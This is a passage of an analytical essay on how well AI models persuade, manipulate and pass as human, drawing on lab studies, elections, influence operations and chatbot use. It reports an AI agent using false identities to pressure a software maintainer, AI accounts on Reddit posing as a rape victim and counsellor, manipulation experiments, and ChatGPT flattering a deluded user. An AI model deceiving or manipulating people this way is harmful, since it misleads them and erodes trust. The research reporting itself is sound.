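That average comes from participants in the studies that first validated the tests, who were not therapists or mediators. The models therefore scored well above the middle of the human range, but not necessarily at the top. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new questions for all five tests and gave the original and new versions to a total of 467 people. They concluded that the model was proficient at writing such tests as well as solving them. Memorised answers are a weaker explanation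 for its ability to write tests than for its scores.

Other tests have given similar results. In *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, ChatGPT-4 scored 97 out of 100 on a scale of emotional awareness, which asks how two people would feel in a series of scenes. French men average 56 and French women 59, so the model was more than four standard deviations above either average. Google's Bard also scored 97. Precise words for emotions score higher on this scale, which favours a system trained on an enormous amount of text, and scores this close to the maximum make it hard to tell which model is better. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar advantage at judging how to behave in social situations.

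In all these tests, someone has already noticed the important facts and written them down. A persuader in a real conversation has to notice them herself, for example that the other person has gone quiet. The closest evidence from conversations is the fundraising experiment, in which people rated Claude as more empathetic than professional canvassers.

### Passing as human

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge should exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. Jones and Bergen ran this test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), first releasing their results in 2025. Judges talked with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) also gives the results of a replication with 15-minute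 conversations.

| System | Conversation | Judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without a persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5 with a persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
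| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

The persona was a set of instructions to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. A perfect imitation of a person would score 50%, because judges would only be able to guess. GPT-4.5 scored 73% because it fitted the judges' idea of a human better than the real people did. Judges tended to trust partners who made small typing errors or didn't know things.

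Matching people's expectations so closely is a social skill, but the researchers had worked out which character would meet them. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models could appear human but seemed less able to work out how to do so.

A Finnish experiment removed most of this help. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write its own instructions. They added only a rule that its answers should be about as long as the human's answers. They expected it to fail because its training data probably contained much less Finnish than English, and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language.

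Each game lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Judges who relied on language, especially slang, were wrong more often than right, while those who asked about memories, tastes and feelings did a little better. With only 36 games, the judges' true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The researchers counted the model as passing if the judges did not do significantly better than chance, and a small sample makes passing easier.

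Judges can do better when they know what to ask. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Judges have also had some success in larger tests. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted with one partner for two minutes, then judged whether it was a person or a bot. They were right 68% of the time overall, and 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests across six tasks, from conversation to describing pictures, and describes the gap between people and AI as narrowing but not closed.

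Passing as human probably matters more for fraud than for argument. The conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories worked whether or not people thought they were talking to a person, but a machine that poses as someone's grandson to ask for money has to convince the victim that it is human.

### Acting on a prediction

Negotiating well requires both knowing what the other side wants and using that knowledge. The survey reports that models that are good at answering questions about other minds do not always use those answers when they have to act.

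Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested this with two games that require a player to anticipate an opponent. In one, the player is an employee who chooses in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. Shirking pays only if there is no inspection. The employer was a computer program that adapted to the employee's likely choices. Some models also played with instructions to predict the employer's choice before making their own. Their average scores were:

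| Model | Normal instructions | Told to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |

The 67 human players averaged between 26.6 and 27.8, so GPT-5 and the better-instructed GPT-4.1 were at about the human level. Predicting first helped all three models, even though Gemini's predictions were wrong more often than right and DeepSeek's were no better than guesses. The instructions may have helped by making the models change their choices more often, since groups that switched more also tended to earn more.

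The other game was rock-paper-scissors against programs of increasing sophistication. They ranged from one that made no predictions about the player to one that took account of how the player would try to predict its moves. GPT-5 adjusted to each program and did better than the 184 human players. But people had only three seconds to choose, and GPT-5 had no such limit. The programs also followed fixed rules, and a real person might have been harder to predict.

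Knowing what the other side wants does not guarantee a good deal either. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had AI agents bargain over several issues at once. When the researchers told an agent what the other side wanted, it took this into account early and accurately, but did not reliably get better terms. It often gave the other side what they wanted without getting enough in return, whereas a skilled seller who learns that a buyer badly needs fast delivery will charge for it. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers.

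This weakness may come from training chatbots to be helpful, in which case a developer could probably reduce it. The agents also bargained only with each other, so the experiment doesn't show how they would do against people. AI agents can at least reach deals with people. In *PieArena* (2026), students negotiated with AI agents at the end of a course and reached agreement in 92% of 89 sessions in one exercise and 93% of 55 in another. These rates don't show how well the agents bargained, because a negotiator can reach agreement every time by accepting bad terms.

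An AI may not need to understand people in this way to persuade them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared the model o3 with human persuaders, who earned a dollar each time they succeeded. The persuader could see what the listener knew and wanted in some rounds but not in others. The study concludes that models can persuade people without planning around what is in their minds.

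### Diplomacy and Werewolf

The best-known result against people in a negotiation game came in 2022 in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players negotiate in private between moves, and their promises are not binding (*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, 2025). They need allies and have to judge when those allies will turn on them.

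Cicero, Meta's program for playing the board game Diplomacy, combined a small language model with a separate program for planning moves. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) cites a later analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues, who found that Cicero won mainly because it chose better moves, not because it communicated better. Their finding counts against the view, which some people took from Cicero's results, that AI could already out-negotiate humans.

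Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, gives it a little more credit in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), where he describes how it learned to exploit features of the negotiation phase. He also saw unexpected strategies from Diplodocus, which Meta built for a version of Diplomacy without talking. It once moved early into an Austrian home centre, which human players would often treat as an act of war. Since a program can play this well without talking, winning at Diplomacy does not test social skill alone.

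Werewolf depends much more on talking. A few players are secretly werewolves, and the others have to identify them through discussion and vote them out. In *CaM-Wolf* (2026), human players won 45.2% of their games, while an AI agent of a standard design, ReAct, won 20.0%. The agent drew an average of 3.45 out of 5 possible votes against it per game, compared with 0.31 for the humans. The human in the game voted against it 88% of the time. The study used ReAct as a baseline to improve on, so better agents may arouse less suspicion.

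Some developers deal with this weakness by adding a separate program. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) describes an agent for the similar game Avalon that uses one to track how likely each player is to be on the evil side. The rules of a game can also help machines. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) notes that one earlier comparison with people made players speak in strict turns, which may favour AI because people normally interrupt and choose when to speak.

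### Manipulation

Yudkowsky played a confined AI in informal role-plays and reported persuading some opponents to let it out, but the transcripts are unpublished. Researchers have since run controlled studies of manipulation for more ordinary aims than escape.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) describes an experiment in which 233 people discussed purchases and personal conflicts with an AI. One version of the AI tried to help them, another had a hidden aim, and a third had both a hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics. Both manipulative versions shifted people's choices, but adding the tactics did not clearly make the AI more effective.

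Google DeepMind ran a much larger test of Gemini 3 Pro. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to make decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. About a third read cards that gave a one-sided case. The rest talked with the model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to move them in a particular direction. For half of the people who talked with it, the model was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. For the others, it was told not to deceive or invent information.

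On public policy, both versions of the model were better than the cards at strengthening people's existing views and getting them to agree to sign a petition. The manipulative version was no better than the other, although 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the other version's. On investments, both versions changed more people's minds than the cards did and got more people to invest part of a bonus payment. The manipulative version had a clear advantage only at strengthening people's existing preferences. On supplements, it changed more minds than the cards or the other version.

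Manipulative tactics therefore helped on some subjects but not on others, and using more of them did not consistently increase the effect. This fits the earlier finding that telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in nearly every comparison, so findings from one country may not hold in another.

Talking with Gemini influenced people more than reading the cards did. But the study had no human manipulators, so it can't show whether Gemini manipulates people better than a con artist does. The stakes were also low, because causing real harm would be unethical. The researchers invented the funds and supplements, and participants could lose only a small bonus.

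*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) studied shopping, a setting closer to everyday life. People chose a real e-book, some with help from a chatbot that steered them towards sponsored titles. Afterwards, they could keep the book or swap it for a dollar. Steering changed which books people chose, but made no detectable difference to how many kept them. The sponsored books may have been just as good, but the result also suggests that people steered by an AI may not feel the regret that would make them more wary next time.

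### Tests designed for people

High scores on these tests could overstate a model's social skill because the questions may have been in its training data. This is a particular worry for standard psychological tests, which researchers have published and discussed for years. New questions reduce the problem. Live conversations also reduce it, because a model cannot memorise what a judge will ask.

A harder problem is that a good score on a short test may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. Psychologists use short tests because, in people, the answers tend to go together with other abilities. Someone who passes a written first-aid exam can probably also tie a bandage, because the same course taught both, but a machine that has read the manual may pass without being able to tie one. Similarly, a model could know how best to comfort a grieving colleague but fail to notice that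 one was grieving. The results so far are uneven. Models do very well on emotional-intelligence tests, about as well as people in a game of anticipation, and badly at getting something in return for a concession. Some of this unevenness may come from comparing different models, since no study gave the same model all the tests.

The longest conversation in these tests lasted less than two hours. A diplomat or a swindler may need to stay consistent for months, remember who has heard which story and recover when caught in a lie. In other kinds of work, people were still more reliable than AI on long tasks, so a model that passes as human for an hour may not be able to do so for a month.

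Defenders of the tests can reply that psychologists have the same doubts about testing people. Paul Bloom and Tim German argued in *Two Reasons to Abandon the False Belief Task as a Test of Theory of Mind* (2000) that children need other abilities to pass the task, and that understanding minds involves much more than passing it. Sceptics have also suggested that apes pass by following a simple rule. If we still count a pass as some evidence about a child, we need a reason not to count it for a machine. GPT-3.5's failure on Ullman's transparent bag test was a good reason, but someone would have to find a similar failure in each later model.

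Repeated gains on different kinds of test are also harder to dismiss than a single high score. Models have passed as human with American students, online volunteers and Finns, in conversations lasting from five minutes to more than an hour. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 under the same instructions in the employee game, where it could not have looked up the employer's next move. Memorised answers might explain the emotional-intelligence scores, but they can't easily explain these other results.

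However, agreement between tests only rules out faults that the tests don't share. Nearly all these tests were short, typed exchanges between strangers with little at stake, so more results of the same kind won't show what a model could do in a long relationship. To find out whether it could deceive someone for a month, researchers would have to let it try, and few ethics committees would allow that if the person had much to lose.

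## AI persuasion outside the laboratory

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He added that this could have very strange results, as Lee (2023) reported in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. His forecast is about what AI can do, so it could come true without affecting anyone's daily life. It has already come true by one narrow measure, since AI models beat champion debaters at changing people's opinions in typed conversations. But if AI were superhuman at persuasion in a wider sense, political campaigns, propagandists and others who already spend heavily on persuasion should be getting better results by now.

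### Advertisements made with AI

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made advertisements in the whole 2024 election cycle. Its counts for 2026 come from its September report, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and two news stories, IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) and NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026).

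| Count | Advertisements | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| To 11 October | 220 | $137 million |
| Reported after the election | Not given | At least $187 million |

The project finds these advertisements through news reports, AI disclaimers and its own staff, who look for AI-made images. It is sure to miss some, because no federal law requires a disclaimer and 69% of the advertisements in its September count had none.

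More than 90% of the $187 million supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, told NHPR that the advertisements were not necessarily pivotal, partly because many were absurd. One showed four left-wing politicians in bronze armour plotting inside a Trojan horse. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, could not think of a memorable advertisement. A programmer in Dallas remembered only that the ones he saw had seemed clearly fake to him.

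However, these advertisements are a poor test of AI's ability to persuade. Campaign staff presumably still decided what most of the advertisements would argue, while the software replaced cameras and actors. IBTimes UK reports one ad maker's estimate that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000. Advertisements also can't answer a viewer's objections. Simon (2026) notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that conversations with AI in one large experiment were 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message.

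### Conversations by text message

A few campaigns used AI in ways closer to the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, whose campaign had a chatbot text voters and talk with anyone who answered. The chatbot sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with it.

Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, a firm that runs such bots, told CBS News that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. This is a vendor's claim about its own work, not a result from Parsi's campaign. If it held there too, between 0.17% and 0.34% of the people Parsi's campaign texted had a long conversation, or about 40 to 80 people. Suppose each of them moved by 13.9 points out of 100, the AI's average effect in the experiments with debaters. The average for everyone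 on the list would then move by

0.0017 × 13.9 ≈ 0.02 points to 0.0034 × 13.9 ≈ 0.05 points.

Counting all 400 people who talked with the bot, however briefly, raises this only to about 0.24 points.

Even these estimates are probably too high, because most of the effect in the experiments faded within months and voters seem harder to move on candidates than on policies. In the election study by Lin and colleagues, chatbots that discussed policy moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Kamala Harris and Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Trump. If each long conversation moved someone by 4 points, the average person on Parsi's list would move by about 0.01 points.

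Parsi's reply rate does not seem unusually low compared with Vector Political's own totals. The firm says it sent more than 3 million texts and had more than 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2%. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) gives a response rate of 5% to 10%, but this may include people who replied only to say "stop".

Still, 35,000 conversations is more than three times as many as a typical canvasser in the experiments had held in their career. The bots can talk with large numbers of people, but most of the people they contact don't answer.

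Parsi also had aims other than changing minds. The bot's software scored voters on how much they agreed with him, and he then telephoned many of those who disagreed most.

### Why the election results settle little

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli treats the midterms as evidence that AI persuasion does not work in practice. He argues that if AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans, who paid for most of them, should have done better than the polls predicted. They instead did worse, with polls understating the Democrats' lead by about 4 points on average across 27 races for governor and the Senate (Pew Research Center, *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, 2026).

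This error probably had little to do with AI, though. Strength In Numbers' *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026) puts the average miss at 3.5 points, compared with a usual 2.8, and attributes most of the error to pollsters' guesses about who would vote. In 25 cases where a poll's figure for likely voters was more Republican than its figure for all registered voters, the likely-voter figures missed the result by 4.4 points on average and the registered-voter figures by 2.6. Anna Greenberg, a Democratic pollster, told MTPR in *How well did polls predict the blue wave?* (2026) that many new people voted, and that pollsters had adjusted their figures cautiously because Democrats are more willing to answer surveys.

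Errors of this size could easily hide an AI effect of half a point in the Republicans' favour. Republicans might have lost by more without their advertisements. Voters won over by an advertisement in September would already have counted as Republican in the October polls, so only a change in the last days of the campaign could have surprised the pollsters. For the same reasons, a Republican victory would not have shown that the advertisements worked.

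A randomised trial in which a campaign texts only half of its list would rarely be practical because the average effect is so small. If voters' ratings of a candidate have a standard deviation of 30 points, the campaign would need about 5.6 million people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.05 points. A better trial would include only the people who reply, and have the bot discuss something neutral with a random half of them. About 900 people in each group would then be enough to detect a shift of 4 points, and a firm that has held 35,000 conversations could find that many.

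### Covert influence operations

Propagandists have fewer scruples than most campaigns and can work for years. OpenAI publishes reports on covert influence operations that use ChatGPT. In these operations, people hide who they are and try to sway public opinion through deception. OpenAI rates the operations on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020. The scale runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation's material spreads beyond its own accounts.

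| Category | What the operation achieved | Example from OpenAI's 2026 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posts on one platform, with no spread | Chinese posts about American tariffs |
| 2 | Spread on one platform, or several platforms with no spread | Iranian social media posts |
| 3 | Several platforms, with signs of spread to real audiences | A Russian-promoted "expert community" |
| 4 | Publication in established media | Iranian articles under false names |
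| 5 | Comment by politicians or celebrities | A Russian-run research centre |
| 6 | A change in policy or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None |

The early operations achieved very little. Tadepalli reports that none of the five in OpenAI's first report scored above 2, and that many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Some later ones did no better. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and OpenAI found no evidence that its posts had spread in any meaningful way. The other criticised American tariffs, and OpenAI put it in Category 1.

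More elaborate operations have since scored higher. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed accounts promoting a supposed expert community called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. The social media posts got few views, but related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category 3.

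In October, OpenAI reported its first Category 5 operation. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*, Russian operators had set up a "Social Research Center" that tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Local people worked for it without knowing who was behind it, and politicians in several countries probably commented on its material. A separate Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists.

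Writing a month later, Tadepalli relied on OpenAI's first report and still called these operations ineffective, so his account is out of date. But the Russian operation is weak evidence that AI is good at persuading people. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published material seems to have been original research by its human staff. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports, according to OpenAI's statement in Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*. They also asked it to find events they could take credit for.

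The Iranian operation used AI more directly, to edit the articles and write to editors. It also generated social media comments, but OpenAI found little evidence that people engaged with them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. Although the operators had the same tools for both jobs, the articles reached people because editors published them to an existing readership.

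The Breakout Scale does not measure how many people changed their minds, so a politician who denounces a forged letter can raise an operation's score as much as one who believes it. OpenAI also sees only the operations that use its models and that it detects, and the most skilful ones may be the hardest to detect.

### The Reddit experiment

The strongest claim for AI persuasion outside the laboratory comes from an experiment that University of Zurich researchers secretly ran on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it and credit any reply that changes their mind. The researchers posted AI-written replies from accounts that looked like ordinary users'. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) reports that the accounts were better at changing minds than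 about 98% of real users.

The people who replied to these accounts had not agreed to take part in an experiment and did not know they were talking to an AI. The AI also invented identities to suit its arguments, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. After the forum's moderators made the experiment public, the researchers decided not to publish the results, so they never went through peer review.

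These lies were a serious ethical failure and make the result hard to interpret. An honest user can't claim whatever personal experience would be most convincing in each discussion. If the AI won people over because they believed it had lived through what it described, it was manipulating them, and its score is weak evidence of its skill at argument. Linch thinks the deception makes the experiment more realistic in one respect, because anyone who used AI to gain power illegitimately would lie too. This seems right, but without a published study we can't tell how much the false identities added.

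Even if the result is accurate, the AI did not have to get anyone's attention, because people came to the forum to hear the other side. That makes them more like the volunteers in the experiments than like someone who gets an unsolicited campaign text.

### Getting people to listen

Tadepalli and Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies the effects of AI on society, think attention is the main reason the experiments differ from real life. A canvasser, unlike a researcher with paid volunteers, has to keep someone from closing the door. Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part, and says it is hard to get people's attention and even harder to change their views once you have it.

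Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. Generating the AI's messages costs almost nothing, so most of the $48 to $75 presumably pays for reaching people. A more persuasive AI would lower the cost per persuaded voter, but not below the cost of getting one person to listen. Suppose that costs $6, and one listener in ten changes their mind, so each persuaded voter costs $60. An AI twice as persuasive would cut that to $30, and one that persuaded every listener would cut it to $6.

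Trust affects whether people listen at all. In 2024 an Ohio candidate, Matthew Diemer, tried an AI system that made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes. According to DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't*, he said nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing that the caller was an AI volunteer. In the experiments on conspiracy beliefs, AI persuaded people even when they knew they were talking to an AI, but those people had already agreed to talk. A persuader that admits to being an AI may lose many listeners but little of its influence over those who stay.

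The campaign bots also did not use the methods that had worked best in experiments. Tom Carroll, whose company Convos supplies such bots, told KERA News that the long political text message is over. His company advises campaigns to have the bot write a sentence, introduce itself and ask a question. Vector Political trained its bot in deep canvassing, which was one of the least effective instructions that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested. With short messages, the AI loses most of its advantage in speed and volume, although long ones might drive away even more people.

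Safeguards limit the bots too. Convos restricts its bot to campaign-approved material, and Vector Political has a second bot check each answer. These precautions reduce the risk of false claims, but also the number of facts a bot can use. North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant.

Most campaigns have barely tried AI persuasion. In 2024, three technology companies said campaigns would buy their tools only if the public would never find out. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (April 2026) reported that Republicans were adopting AI quickly while Democrats held back, and that AI agents to phone voters and persuade them were still only planned. By July, Convos had worked with about half of the 100 campaigns it was aiming for that year. At this stage of adoption, AI persuasion could be very effective without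 having changed a national result.

### Chatbots that people already use

Hundreds of millions of people choose to open a chatbot every week, so the makers of popular chatbots don't have to win their attention. Some users talk with a chatbot for hours a day and tell it things they have told nobody else, which gives it much more access to them than a campaign has.

In August 2025 the *New York Times* described a Canadian recruiter who spent about 300 hours in three weeks talking with ChatGPT. He came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked ChatGPT many times whether he was deluded, and it reassured him. He stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to another company's chatbot, which told him it was almost certainly not real. Several families have also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed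 to a relative's death.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, and that about 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It claimed 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. We can't tell from these figures how many were ill or lonely before they started using ChatGPT. A four-week study of 981 people by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that heavier users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers did not control how much each person used it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it.

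These cases are doubtful examples of persuasion. The recruiter's chatbot was not pursuing a goal of making him believe in new mathematics. Developers had trained it partly on users' approval, and users tend to approve of agreement, so it praised his idea and built on it. Agreeing with someone is much easier than changing their mind and requires no special insight into people. But the cases show that repeated contact can have a far greater effect on a vulnerable person than any 15-minute experiment has produced. A chatbot that was trying to persuade someone, and had the same regular contact with them, would have an advantage that none of the debaters or canvassers had.

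### Linch's four levels

Linch tries to weigh the experiments and the record outside them together. He uses four levels of persuasive ability, which he calls crude:

1. The level of a median person.
2. The level of a median professional at their own work, such as a salesman making sales or a diplomat negotiating.
3. The best human level, such as Henry Kissinger at diplomacy or Bill Clinton at talking politics in person.
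4. Genuinely superhuman persuasion, meaningfully better than the best people in several important respects.

In October 2026 Linch placed current AI between the first two levels, even though it can beat champion debaters. His idea of persuasion is much broader than winning an argument and includes capturing attention, building relationships, negotiating and even inventing new ideologies. He also gives more weight to his general impression of AI's effects in the world than to the experiments, which he considers contrived.

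The level he assigns seems reasonable as a description of what AI achieves in use, but it is less reliable as a measure of ability, because small effects could come from a weak persuader or from a strong one that few people have used well. A single level also hides how unevenly AI performs on different tests of social skill.

### Unused ability and the problem of reach

Linch suspects that current models can do more than experiments or campaigns have shown. He compares two results for GPT-4o. When OpenAI had the model write arguments like those on r/ChangeMyView and paid people to rate them, it scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. In the Zurich experiment, AI accounts reached the 98th. But the comparison can't show how much ability is going unused, because OpenAI measured how good the arguments seemed to raters, while the Zurich experiment counted changed minds and allowed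 the AI to lie about who it was.

A more general reply to Tadepalli and Simon is that getting attention is itself a social skill, so an AI that greatly exceeded people in social skill should be better at that too. The Russian operators in Latin America got their material noticed by recruiting local staff who interviewed real experts, and the Iranian operators did so by writing to editors. An AI agent could do most of this work by email, and ChatGPT already helped write the letters to editors.

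In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused its request. A request can look more reasonable when several people appear to support it, and human swindlers use the same trick. It failed in this case because the agent needed one particular person's consent. An agent that needed only one person out of thousands to agree could try someone else after a refusal.

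People's limited time restricts how much attention any AI could win, and if many AIs compete for that time, each will get less of it. People could also have their own AI screen their messages, as they now use filters for junk mail. The most effective way to overcome these obstacles may be to give people something they want. For example, someone who ignores every campaign text may listen to a chatbot that has spent a year helping with her tax returns and her daughter's homework.
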